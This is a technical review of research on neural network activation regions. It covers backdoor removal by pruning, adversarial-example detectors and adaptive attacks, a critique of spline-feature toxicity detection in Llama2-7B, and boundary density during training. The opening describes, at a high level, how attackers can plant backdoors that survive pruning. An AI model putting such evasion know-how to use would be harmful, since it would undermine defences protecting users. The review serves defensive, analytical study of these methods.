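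Removing the neurons disabled the backdoor, which is stronger evidence than a difference in averages. But it does not isolate a small "backdoor circuit", because the triggers stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the channels had been removed, and the first channels removed were inactive with or without a trigger.

Dormancy also explains why further training on clean data often failed to remove a backdoor. Clean examples rarely switch the trigger's neurons on, so training on them barely changes those neurons' incoming weights. With the spoken digits, the trigger still worked 44% of the time after further training alone, compared with 2% after pruning and then further training.

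Liu and colleagues showed that backdoors need not use dormant neurons, because an attacker who expects pruning can plant one that uses the same neurons as clean inputs. For the spoken digits, pruning such a network enough to give the earlier level of protection would have lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points. Pruning followed by further training still reduced the success rate of these backdoors to 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs. They also point out that a backdoor can depend on how strongly neurons fire instead of which ones fire. A clean input and a triggered one could then have the same on/off code, and no method based only on that code could tell them apart.

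### Attackers who know about the detector

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows about the defence and tries to defeat both it and the classifier. NIST recommends adaptive tests for any new defence, noting that defences have repeatedly looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. High accuracy on a fixed set of adversarial images, like those in the 2022 and 2023 papers by Jamil and colleagues, does not show how a detector would perform against an adaptive attacker.

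Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet against adaptive attacks, which target the detector as well as the classifier. In the depth-map application, a single SafetyNet detector let 9.7% of fake scenes pass as real with no attack, 9.9% when an attack targeted only the classifier, and 16.3% when it targeted both. Lu and colleagues argue that SafetyNet is hard to defeat because its codes change in jumps, which gives an attacker little gradient to follow. This makes gradient-based search harder, but it does not rule out adversarial images that the detector would accept.

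Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that reliable detection would be a much greater achievement than it appears. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly classifies a clean image x, and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within a distance ε of x. Someone with unlimited computing time could turn it into a classifier that needs no option to reject:

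1. Take an altered image within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
2. Otherwise, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for any that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search must succeed, because x is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. A detector robust at distance ε therefore implies a classifier robust at ε/2. The proof covers every detector, whether it uses bits or magnitudes.

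Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied the existence of classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

Jamil and colleagues (2022) tested one altered copy of each image per attack, not every possible change of the same size, so the 90% accuracy they reported does not conflict with the theorem. If their FGSM detector were that accurate against every change of up to 0.01 per input value, the theorem would imply that a similarly accurate classifier exists that withstands every change of up to 0.005.

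## Detecting toxic text from a language model's MLP regions

Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar reduced the state of a language model's neurons to seven numbers per layer and trained a simple classifier to detect toxic text from them. The classifier reached an AUROC of 99.18%, compared with 82.08% for the best existing detector they tested. Much of this performance probably comes from recognising a text's source, because AUROC fell to 89.80% when the researchers added harmless comments from the same source as many of the toxic ones.

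### Seven numbers per layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through every layer's MLP separately, so it has its own activation code there. Llama2-7B, the main model in the study, has 32 layers with 11,008 gated neurons each. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar count a neuron as on if its gate is positive, although these gates are smooth. A 100-token text has a code of about 35 million bits. Seven features per layer reduce this to 224 numbers for a text of any length.

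Four of the features describe the share of the layer's gates that are on, meaning positive. The method computes this share for each token, then takes the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation across the text's tokens.

The other three features are the minimum, mean and standard deviation, across tokens, of each token's distance to the nearest boundary. If neuron k has gate value h_k and gate weights w_k, its boundary is |h_k|/‖w_k‖ away from the token. The token's distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest of these distances over all the layer's neurons.

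For example, take a text of two tokens and a layer of three neurons whose gate weights have norms 1, 2 and 1:

| Token | Gate values | Share on | Distances to boundaries | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, −1, 0.5 | 0.67 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | −1, −3, 0.2 | 0.33 | 1, 1.5, 0.2 | 0.2 |

The share features are 0.5 (mean), 0.33 (minimum), 0.67 (maximum) and 0.24 (standard deviation). The distance features are 0.35 (mean), 0.2 (minimum) and 0.21 (standard deviation).

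The code listing in the preprint computes the third feature as a minimum instead of a maximum, which would make it a copy of the second. If the experiments used that code, each layer supplied only six different numbers.

The features record how many gates are on, but not which ones. The two tokens above have the codes 101 and 001. Tokens with the codes 110 and 010 would give the same four share features. In a real layer, two tokens could each open half of the gates and have no open gates in common.

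A count also doesn't measure what the neurons do once their gates are open. Gerstner and Schütze sort gated neurons into six classes by comparing the directions of their gate, input and output weights. "Depletion" neurons, for instance, remove the direction of their own gate vector from the representation that the model passes from layer to layer, but they count toward the share of active gates like any other neuron.

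### The reported results

The main test set, Omni-Toxic, has two kinds of toxic text. The first kind consists of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters labelled as toxic for Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The researchers made the second kind by inserting one toxic sentence at a random position in each of 20,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. These sentences came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated data set for research on hate speech. The non-toxic texts include the original 20,000 documents and 15,000 general-knowledge questions from the Dolly data set.

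The researchers also tested the features on Jigsaw's comments alone. They used two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees:

| Test | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Toxic | 224 features, logistic regression | 99.18% |
| Omni-Toxic | Features from three layers, random forest | 95.68% |
| Omni-Toxic | Best existing detector | 82.08% |
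| Toxicity test with clean Jigsaw comments added | 224 features, logistic regression | 89.80% |
| Jigsaw "toxic" label, split of the training data | All training labels | 88.49% |
| Jigsaw "toxic" label, split of the training data | 10% of training labels | 87.32% |
| Official Jigsaw test set | Spline features | 99.88% |

Across the six labels on Jigsaw's comments, AUROC on the split of the training data ranged from 88.49% for "toxic" to 96.29% for "severe toxic" and averaged 91.61%. Features from a second model, Mistral-7B, gave nearly the same average, 91.76%. The result therefore does not depend on one particular model, though the same team ran both tests on the same comments.

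The researchers also report that the three-layer version beat the best existing detector by 12.6 points, which would make its AUROC 94.68% instead of 95.68%. This version took about five milliseconds per text. The features require very little extra computation if the language model is already running.

The comparison on Omni-Toxic gives the new spline classifier an advantage. It was trained on labelled examples from the same mixture of sources as the test, while the six existing detectors were trained on other data, mostly comments from Jigsaw's competitions. The existing detectors are also related to BERT, an older type of language model that usually reads at most 512 tokens, so they could have missed a toxic sentence near the end of a long document. Training on Jigsaw's comments gave some of them an advantage too, but none had been trained to find one bad sentence in a patent or a file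 of code.

### Recognising a text's source

Before testing for toxicity, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar tested whether the features could identify a text's source. Five of the seven sources came from the Pile (computer code, maths problems, legal documents, biomedical abstracts and patents), and the other two were Dolly questions and clean Jigsaw comments. Logistic regression on Llama2-7B features reached an AUROC of 100% for maths, 99.76% for code, 99.63% for Dolly and 99.33% for clean Jigsaw comments. With only 1% of the training labels, it reached 96.11% for the Jigsaw comments.

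Each of the seven types of feature could do this on its own, and the first few layers were enough. Maths was easy to recognise from any feature at any layer, which the researchers expected because its tokens are distinctive. Early layers tend to reflect a passage's words more than its meaning, so these results suggest the features pick up differences in vocabulary and format.

This ability is a problem for Omni-Toxic because a text's source is correlated with its toxicity. If the non-toxic texts are only Pile documents and Dolly questions, every Jigsaw comment is toxic and every Dolly question is non-toxic.

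Suppose a detector scores texts by source alone, giving every Jigsaw comment a high score, every Pile document a middle score and every Dolly question a low score. It would rank every toxic text above every harmless one, except when both are Pile documents, which would get the same score.

Suppose the test compared all 20,000 toxic Pile documents and about 22,000 toxic comments with 20,000 clean Pile documents and 15,000 questions. Both texts would be Pile documents in 20/42 × 20/35, or about 27%, of the toxic-clean pairs. A detector that ranked half of those pairs correctly by chance, and all the other pairs correctly, would have an AUROC of about 86%. That is higher than the best existing detector's score, although this hypothetical detector has no information about toxicity.

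With an actual score of 99.18%, the classifier must have ranked about 97% of the pairs of Pile documents correctly, even if all its errors were in those pairs. So it could also tell a document with an inserted toxic sentence from one without.

But the inserted sentence comes from a different source than the text around it. A machine-written remark about a group of people would be out of place in a patent or a maths problem even if it were friendly, and the minimum, maximum and standard deviation across tokens are well suited to detecting a few odd tokens in a long text. A good control would insert harmless sentences of the same style into the clean documents. If AUROC stayed near 99%, the features would be responding to toxicity, or at least to hostile vocabulary. If it fell sharply, they would mostly be detecting that a sentence had been inserted, whether or not it was toxic.

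The researchers argue that a linear model on 224 features should be less prone to learning a data set's biases than a large fine-tuned model, because it has fewer parameters. It does have less room to memorise individual texts. But it can still learn a simple shortcut, and their own source test shows that a linear model can identify a text's source almost perfectly.

Later work on other internal features supports this concern. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined probes that detect malicious requests from a model's internal representations. Simple methods that count short word sequences did about as well as the probes. Experiments with cleaned data sets showed that the probes had learned trigger words and instruction patterns rather than harmfulness, which explained why they did poorly on unfamiliar data.

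*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) extends the warning to features that look more meaningful. It tests classifiers that use features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list had 131,072 features. These classifiers were also susceptible to shortcuts in the data, so a detector can be misleading even when its features are interpretable.

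### Mislabelled comments or a shortcut?

The researchers list clean Jigsaw comments among Omni-Toxic's non-toxic texts, but they write in an appendix that the main toxicity evaluation omitted these comments. A separate test in the same appendix included them and gave an AUROC of 89.80% with logistic regression and 89.15% with a random forest.

The main text and the appendix conflict. If both tests had included the clean comments, the same features and classifier would have scored 99.18% and 89.80% on what appears to be the same task. The appendix is more specific and explains the difference in scores, so the main text's description is probably wrong, and the 99.18% probably comes from a test without clean Jigsaw comments.

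Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar attribute the poorer separation when the clean comments are included to mislabelling. They looked at comments with no toxicity label that their classifier scored as toxic, and found several that clearly should have had one. Some are openly abusive, while others are less clear-cut, such as one in which a user asks another what is wrong with them.

Mislabelling certainly occurs, but it would have to be very common to explain the whole drop. Suppose the detector is as good as the headline figure suggests, and a fraction m of the "clean" texts are really toxic. It would rank those texts no lower than the labelled toxic ones, so it would get only half of the pairs involving them right. The expected AUROC is then

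99.18% × (1 − m) + 50% × m.

This equals 89.80% when m is about 0.19, so nearly one in five of the supposedly clean texts would have to be toxic. The proportion among Jigsaw comments would have to be higher, since the Pile documents and Dolly questions in the same group are rarely abusive. A handful of examples chosen because the classifier disagreed with their labels cannot establish an error rate that high.

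Noisy training labels could also make the classifier worse, which this calculation leaves out. But logistic regression does not seem especially fragile. It lost little in the appendix test when given only 5% of the training labels, still scoring 87.82%.

A source shortcut would produce the drop even without an unusual rate of labelling errors. Once the test includes clean comments, the classifier can no longer treat every Wikipedia comment as toxic and has to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. On the split of the Jigsaw training data, it scores 88.49% for the "toxic" label, close to the 89.80% in the appendix. Mislabelling and the shortcut may both contribute, but the shortcut explains the size of the drop much more naturally.

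The Jigsaw result is therefore a better measure of how much the features reveal about toxicity than the Omni-Toxic result. An AUROC of around 90% on comments from a single source is well above chance, so counts of active gates and distances to boundaries retain some information about toxic language. This could, however, be information about vocabulary.

### The official Jigsaw test

The 99.88% on the official Jigsaw test set is hard to reconcile with the other results. The same features scored about 11 points lower for the "toxic" label on a split of the training data, which contains comments of the same kind.

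The 99.88% score also conflicts with the researchers' explanation for the 89.80%, that a large share of Jigsaw's clean comments are really toxic. If that were true, even a perfect detector would score well below 99.88% on the official test, unless raters had labelled the test comments far more accurately.

The labels in the test data are a possible source of error. Some of the test comments did not count towards the competition's results, and their labels are recorded as −1 instead of 0 or 1. A program would count all of these comments as toxic if it checked only for 0, or as clean if it checked only for 1. The loading script published by Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets, removes these comments, as does the copy of the data distributed with the software library TensorFlow. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar do not say how they handled them.

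The researchers seem to have removed the unscored rows for the source test, though they may have prepared the official test differently. Their counts for the source test add up to 201,081 clean Jigsaw comments. Hugging Face lists only 159,571 training comments, so they must have added comments from the official test set. Hugging Face also lists 63,978 scored test comments, which brings the total to 223,549. The clean comments are 90% of that total, which is about right if one comment in ten is toxic.

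Because of the pooling, some test comments may also have been in the training data. This overlap would hardly help a linear model, which cannot memorise so many comments with 224 weights. But a random forest with fully grown trees can nearly memorise its training examples, so overlap could inflate its score considerably. Nothing shows that this happened, but the 99.88% cannot count as evidence until it is reproduced with a documented split.

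### The effect of length

Several of the features depend on the number of tokens in a text. A longer text is more likely to include an unusual token, so its smallest share of active gates tends to be lower and its largest share higher. If the shares are normally distributed and independent across tokens, the largest of 20 averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 200 about 2.7.

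The minimum distance to a boundary is even more sensitive to text length. Each token's nearest boundary is the closest of 11,008, so the distance is usually tiny, and its exact value depends on a single neuron. With ten times as many independent tokens, the smallest distance in the text falls to about a tenth on average. This feature may therefore measure length as much as anything else. The researchers also found it slightly less informative than the other features for recognising a text's source.

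Length could help the classifier on Omni-Toxic because Dolly questions are usually much shorter than Pile documents, but it cannot explain all the results. The mean share of active gates does not automatically change with length, and it identified sources well on its own. Inserting a 20-token sentence into a 500-token document lengthens it by only 4%, too little for length alone to reveal the insertion. A classifier given only the token count would show how much length contributes.

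The researchers cut texts off at 1,024 tokens in the source test. If they also did this in the toxicity test, after inserting the toxic sentences, some documents would have lost the sentence that made them toxic. In a document of 4,096 tokens, a random position is beyond the limit three times out of four. But by the earlier estimate, the classifier ranked at least 97% of the Pile pairs correctly, so at most about 6% of the toxic documents could have lost their sentence. The researchers therefore probably shortened the documents before inserting the sentences, or used a different limit.

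### Missing comparisons

Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar compared their features with already trained toxicity detectors, but not with a probe on the same model's hidden states, which are the vectors it passes from one layer to the next. In Llama2-7B, each token has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at every layer. The gates are computed from those vectors, so they cannot contain information that the vectors lack. If a linear probe on the average hidden state did equally well, the spline features would still be a compact summary, but detection would not require the geometry of regions.

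They also did not repeat the tests with random weights. Random weights may seem a less likely explanation here than for whole codes, because the features do not record which neurons are on. In a random layer without biases, every token should switch on about half of the neurons.

However, the share is not exactly half. With 11,008 independent neurons, it varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, and a given input always produces the same share. For inputs spread evenly in all directions, a random layer's share has a correlation of about 0.8 with a simple linear measurement, the token's position along the average of the neurons' weight vectors. Averaging the share over a text therefore gives a rough estimate of its typical token's position along that direction.

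Thirty-two random layers would give up to 32 such readings. Maths problems contain far more digits and symbols than legal documents, so their average tokens would probably differ along many of these directions. Readings from an untrained Llama might therefore be enough to identify several of the sources quite well. It would be more interesting to test whether they could also separate toxic comments from harmless ones, which would require only new random weights and the same code.

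There is some evidence that training shapes how a model represents toxicity, though it concerns hidden states. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes training Olmo-1B, a small language model, on mixtures with different amounts of toxic text. As the proportion of toxic text rose, the direction for toxicity in the hidden states became less entangled with other features. Random weights could not produce this trend, because only the training data changed. It would be useful to know whether the spline features also detect toxicity better in the models that saw more of it.

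It is also unclear whether summing a layer's activity is a sensible way to detect toxicity. *Redefining Experts* reports that, on the Jigsaw and ToxiCN data sets, features that combine a whole layer signalled toxicity more robustly than single neurons did. This makes it more plausible that a layer-wide summary could work, but such features can weight each neuron differently, whereas the share of active gates weights them all equally.

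### Later work on regions in language models

Two of the three researchers, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, continued the geometric approach in *Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) but did not repeat the toxicity tests. They studied how the number of regions available to an MLP depends on its inputs. They proposed measuring the inputs' dimension by counting the earlier tokens that receive an attention weight above 0.1 in each of the layer's attention heads (parallel units that each determine which earlier tokens to draw on), then adding up the counts. In small models, the number of regions grew with both the number of heads and the length of the text.

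They then gave Llama 3 models school maths questions from the GSM8K-Zero dataset, preceded by up to ten solved examples. Adding examples raised the measured dimension at the first layer. Random tokens in place of the examples also raised it, but did not make correct answers more likely. A rise at the last layer was associated with more correct answers.

The toxicity study should have included a control like the random tokens, which show that a geometric measure in an early layer can change simply because a text is longer. This matters for the three-layer version of the toxicity detector, although it uses different measures. The last-layer result is a correlation and does not show that a higher dimension caused the better answers.

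*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) labels regions instead of counting them. It combines the boundaries of the hidden neurons with the boundaries between the network's final decisions, and labels each region with the decision that applies there. The decision boundaries are necessary because two inputs with the same code can still receive different decisions. Since the labels describe what the network will output, they are not independent evidence that a region corresponds to a concept.

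Other recent work keeps track of which neurons are on. *The Sign Code* (2026) splits each neuron's output into a sign and a magnitude, then disrupts one while preserving the other. In the classification networks it studies, the full pattern of signs was enough to recover the original accuracy, while the magnitudes were largely redundant. This result concerns the sign of each individual neuron, so it doesn't support the idea that the number of positive signs would be enough.

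*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the signs of individual SwiGLU neurons. Each neuron's bit is the sign of its whole activation, not of its gate. The paper represents each of 175 concepts by a set of single tokens and checks whether those tokens share signs at particular neurons more consistently than a sample of 20,000 other tokens does. The concept tokens did so beyond chance for 165 to 175 of the concepts, depending on the setting, while random sets of tokens never did.

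This is much more specific than a count of active gates, but the comparison with random sets of tokens does not replace a comparison with random weights. A trained model gives related words similar vectors, so random neurons would also give those words similar signs. The scores for neurons were also within 0.05 of the scores for the signs of the hidden states themselves, as one would expect if the neurons mostly carried over structure already in their inputs.

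### Comparison with current detectors

Since the spline study, *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) has also used a model's internal state to detect malicious prompts. It treats a prompt's tokens as a cloud of points and estimates how many dimensions the cloud occupies at each layer. It reports 90% to 95% accuracy, substantially better than existing safety tools. The estimated dimension also rises when the meaning of a text is disrupted, so such a detector could respond to strange wording as well as to malicious intent.

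These accuracy figures are not comparable with the spline features' AUROC, because the tasks and data differ. Both measures can also make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. Hu, Piet and colleagues point out in *Toxicity Detection for Free* that toxic prompts are rare in real use, so a detector must raise very few false alarms. When limited to that few false alarms, leading detectors caught only a small share of toxic examples. The paper's method also takes its information directly from the language model.

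The difference between the two main spline results is much larger by this standard. Suppose the scores of toxic and harmless texts follow normal distributions of equal width, and the user accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. A detector with an AUROC of 99.18% would then catch about 86% of toxic texts, while one with an AUROC of 89.80% would catch about 30%. If ten prompts in 10,000 were toxic, the second detector would catch about three and raise about 100 false alarms.

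## How densely region boundaries pack around the data

An input's activation code identifies its region but doesn't show how far the input could move before the code changed. Researchers study this by counting the boundaries near a data point, a measure called local complexity. In several kinds of network, local complexity falls late in training, around the time the network becomes harder to fool with adversarial inputs. Training must therefore move boundaries relative to the data, which the geometry preserved by random weights cannot explain. There is much weaker evidence that this movement causes robustness or predicts it better than simpler measures do.

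### Counting nearby boundaries

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimate local complexity in four steps:

1. Pick P random directions at right angles to one another. In each direction, place one point at distance r on either side of the input. These 2P points are the corners of a small diamond.
2. Compute every first-layer neuron's pre-activation at each corner. If its sign differs between corners, the neuron's boundary cuts the diamond, so count that neuron.
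3. Pass the corners through the layer and repeat the test on the next layer's neurons.
4. Add up the counts from all layers, then average over many data points.

Take the three neurons from the earlier example, with pre-activations x1, x2 and x1 + x2 − 1, and the second-layer neuron that adds their outputs and subtracts 1.5. Around (0.8, 0.6), with r = 0.3 and directions along the axes, the pre-activations are:

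| Corner | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Second-layer neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.6) | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| (0.8, 0.9) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Only the second-layer neuron changes sign, so the local complexity is 1. With r = 0.5, the third neuron changes sign too, and the local complexity rises to 2.

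The count also depends on the diamond's orientation. The third neuron's boundary is 0.28 from the point, but the diamond with r = 0.3 misses it because its corners point in other directions. Turning the diamond by 45 degrees puts a corner just across the boundary.

In the first layer, the test is exact for the chosen diamond, because a flat boundary cuts the diamond only if corners lie on both sides of the boundary. In later layers the test is approximate, because ReLUs bend the neighbourhood and the method tracks only its corners. For example, a network might have one input x, two neurons that output max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), and a third that adds these outputs and subtracts 0.05. Around x = 0 with r = 0.1, the third neuron's pre-activation is 0.05 at both ends of the neighbourhood, so the method does not count that neuron as having a boundary there. But the pre-activation is −0.05 at x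 = 0, so the neuron switches twice between the ends.

A smaller radius reduces such errors. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the distortion of the neighbourhood grew almost exponentially with depth for large radii but stayed low for radii up to 0.014. Humayun and colleagues mostly used r = 0.005 and 25 directions, far fewer than the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. They also compared their estimate with exact region counts from SplineCam at 20 stages of training a small MNIST network, and the two curves had similar shapes. The estimate therefore seems suitable for tracking one network during training, even if its absolute value means little.

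### Boundaries move late in training

In grokking, a network fits its training data almost perfectly long before it performs well on test data. Researchers first saw it in small networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed.

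The claim that deep networks "always" grok depends on a broader definition of grokking. Humayun and colleagues include cases where ordinary test accuracy rises early but accuracy on adversarial examples rises much later, which they call delayed robustness. They measured it by attacking test examples throughout training with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly takes small steps that increase the network's error, while keeping every input value within ε of its original value.

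Local complexity around the data typically fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training examples, then fell again. The first fall was missing in some networks that started with unusually large weights. Humayun and colleagues call the last phase "region migration".

In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the density of region boundaries began its final fall after about 10,000 of 100,000 training steps, and adversarial accuracy began to rise at about the same time. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 also began to gain robustness after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on adversarial images as on clean ones. Delayed robustness also appeared in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, and a 12-layer language model trained on Shakespeare.

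The researchers used SplineCam to map region boundaries on two-dimensional slices through three MNIST images. Late in training, these boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In one network, two patches near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, about three times as many as two patches of the same area further away, which contained 33,273 and 32,018. However, two-dimensional slices show very little of a 784-dimensional space.

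Late migration is compatible with Pérez-Corral and colleagues' finding that codes usually settle before weights do. A boundary can move further from an image without crossing it, so the image's code stays the same. The smaller regions that He and colleagues reported near the data could come from the middle phase, when boundaries gather there.

Robustness came earlier in wider and deeper networks, with larger batches, and with additional training data with correct labels. Adding data with random labels delayed region migration.

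Batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each neuron's pre-activations using statistics from a batch of examples, is the clearest exception to the claim that delayed robustness always occurs. In image networks that used it, delayed robustness either did not occur or came much later. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation's tendency to place region boundaries close to the training data. They also describe batch normalisation as nearly universal in high-performing networks, so their main result may not apply to many image classifiers in use.

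PGD can also overstate robustness because it depends on gradients, which may become tiny when a network grows very confident. Humayun and colleagues therefore repeated one test with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, and still found a late rise in robustness. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues also used AutoAttack in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), and robustness and region migration emerged together in their networks too, including vision transformers and the language model Pythia 160M. A weak attack is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the pattern.

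### A theory of boundary density

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity as the expected density of region boundaries around an input, averaged over the data. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly, and calculate the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume in a ball around the input. The ball is vanishingly small, so they don't have to choose a radius.

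For one neuron with pre-activation wx − β, the boundary density at x is |w|ρ(wx), where ρ is the normal distribution's density with mean β and standard deviation σ. If w = 2, β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the boundary is centred on x = 0.5, where the density is 8.0. The density falls to 1.1 at x = 0.6 and almost zero at x = 0.8.

For a whole network, Patel and Montúfar derive

LC ≈ Σᵢ E[‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ ρᵢ(zᵢ(x))],

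where zᵢ is neuron i's pre-activation before the bias, ∇zᵢ is its gradient with respect to the input, and E is an average over the data and the noise. The gradient appears because a neuron with a steep pre-activation takes a wider range of values near x, so more of the possible biases put its boundary there. The sum includes a neuron only if a path of active neurons connects it to the output. It therefore leaves out some boundaries that cannot affect the output, which the diamond method would count.

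The theory then connects density to total variation (TV), defined here as the average norm of the gradient of the network's output over the data. Leaving out two correction terms that can be small, the result is

TV ≤ C × LC / (Lc),

where L is the number of layers and c is a constant related to the noise. C is the largest amount by which the rest of the network, after any layer, can magnify a change in that layer's output. Low local complexity therefore guarantees small output gradients only if C does not grow.

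Patel and Montúfar prove a link between total variation (TV) and robustness for networks with a single input. Suppose the output at x exceeds γ, and a negative output would mean the other class. If the data density is at least p everywhere within ε of x and TV is at most pγ, the network assigns no point within ε of x to the other class. To reach that class, the output would have to fall by more than γ, and the slope needed for that would push TV above pγ. The proof does not cover images, which have many dimensions. Adversarial images may also lie where natural images are rare, so an average over natural images barely reflects the slopes there.

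In a network trained on MNIST with initial weights twice the usual size, local complexity and total variation both fell late in training as robustness rose. With initial weights of the usual size, robustness still rose as local complexity fell, but total variation sometimes increased. Patel and Montúfar attribute these increases to growth in C.

The scale of the output may also matter. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles both total variation and the gaps between class scores, but changes no prediction. A robustness measure should therefore compare the gradient with the margin, which is the gap between the two highest class scores.

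### Density and low-dimensional representations

The theory also covers local rank, the average number of independent directions in which a tiny change to the input alters a layer's pre-activations. If a layer responds to few directions, and to none of them strongly, its neurons' gradients are small in total, which limits the density of boundaries. Patel and Montúfar prove upper and lower bounds relating local rank to this density, provided the gradients have an upper limit and very weak responses are not counted in the rank.

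In four-layer networks trained to map 100 inputs to two outputs, the correlation between local complexity and local rank over six runs was 0.852, 0.957 and 0.985 in the second, third and fourth layers. These high correlations are partly to be expected, since any two quantities that fall during the same training run tend to correlate. On MNIST, local rank changed in a more complicated way, but it still dropped at about the time robustness rose.

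The theory also bounds local complexity by the size of the network's weights, which suggests that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, should reduce it. In Patel and Montúfar's experiments with shallow networks, stronger weight decay made the late fall in local complexity happen earlier and usually left local complexity lower. Humayun and colleagues found no consistent effect on local complexity, and they report in their summary that stronger weight decay delays robustness.

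### Does density add anything to gradient and margin?

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, had already found that in a trained network, boundaries are sparser near training images than elsewhere. They also studied 2,160 fully connected networks, all with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each network, they compared the number of boundaries crossed as an image shifted sideways, counted as flipped code bits, with the average norm of the gradient of the class probabilities.

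The gradient norm tracked the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, but the number of flips generally did not, because larger networks have more bits to flip. Raw counts are therefore unsuitable for comparing networks of different sizes. Flips were more useful for comparing pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. For example, fewer flips went with better generalisation in comparisons of true and random labels, but not in comparisons of optimisation methods. These results concern ordinary test accuracy, so they do not settle which measure better predicts adversarial robustness.

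*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) proves how the region around an input limits how small a change can alter the network's decision. Let d_B be the input's distance to the nearest boundary of its region. Let d_D be its distance to the decision boundary if the region's affine function applied everywhere, which is a margin divided by a gradient norm. If d_D is smaller, it is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision. If d_B is smaller, any change that alters the decision must be at least as large as d_B.

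In the three-neuron network that labels outputs above 2 as "high", the point (0.8, 0.6) has d_B = 0.28. But the decision changes along the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, so d_D is only 0.07. Making the region larger would not make this point more robust. For (8, 6), d_B is 6 and d_D is 8.8, so no change smaller than 6 can alter the label.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, found that a network often assigns points in the same region to different classes. They trained MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and searched the region around each of 1,000 test images. In a standard network trained with a low learning rate, the average region contained points from 8.8 of the ten classes. With a learning rate ten times higher, the average was 1.1, although test accuracy was almost the same (97.8%, compared with 98.0%).

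The result shows that a large region does not guarantee a stable decision. It does not prove that small changes could fool the network, because these regions were so large that points of other classes may have been far from the test image. Batch normalisation made regions smaller, as the work on grokking would suggest, but at the low learning rate, regions in the batch-normalised network contained only 2.6 classes on average.

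None of these studies tests whether local complexity predicts adversarial robustness once margin and gradient are known. In Patel and Montúfar's networks with normal initial weights, local complexity predicted robustness better than the raw gradient norm did, but d_D would be a stronger baseline because it does not depend on the scale of the output.

### Regions in self-supervised networks

Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled data, for example by giving two altered copies of the same image similar representations. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared three supervised and four self-supervised methods, using the same main network for each data set. They counted regions in a flat slice through three images from different classes.

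After 100 passes through MNIST, a supervised classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0% accuracy. SimCLR, a contrastive method that pushes different images' representations apart, had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy. Part of the gap in region count reflects the difference in accuracy. A supervised contrastive network had 11,349 regions at the end of training, but only about 7,200 when its accuracy was close to SimCLR's.

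Muthivhi and van Zyl's results give limited support to their suggestion that region statistics can indicate the quality of a representation. On MNIST, the self-supervised methods SimSiam and BYOL had almost the same number of regions (3,653 and 3,730) but accuracies of 79.2% and 67.7%. Another method, MoCo, had twice as many regions as SimCLR and was 17 percentage points less accurate.

The counts were more informative about representation collapse, in which a network gives nearly every image the same representation. The researchers induced collapse by removing a component of SimSiam that normally prevents it. By about step 150, only 5% of the initial regions remained. The spread of representations, whose fall is the usual warning sign, began to decline steadily only around step 400.

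Collapse also shows why low density is not always desirable. A network that ignores its input is useless, yet it needs no boundaries near the data and no attack can change its output. Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that fewer regions are desirable for robustness, but they based this on earlier work and did not measure adversarial robustness themselves.

### Does moving boundaries make a network robust?

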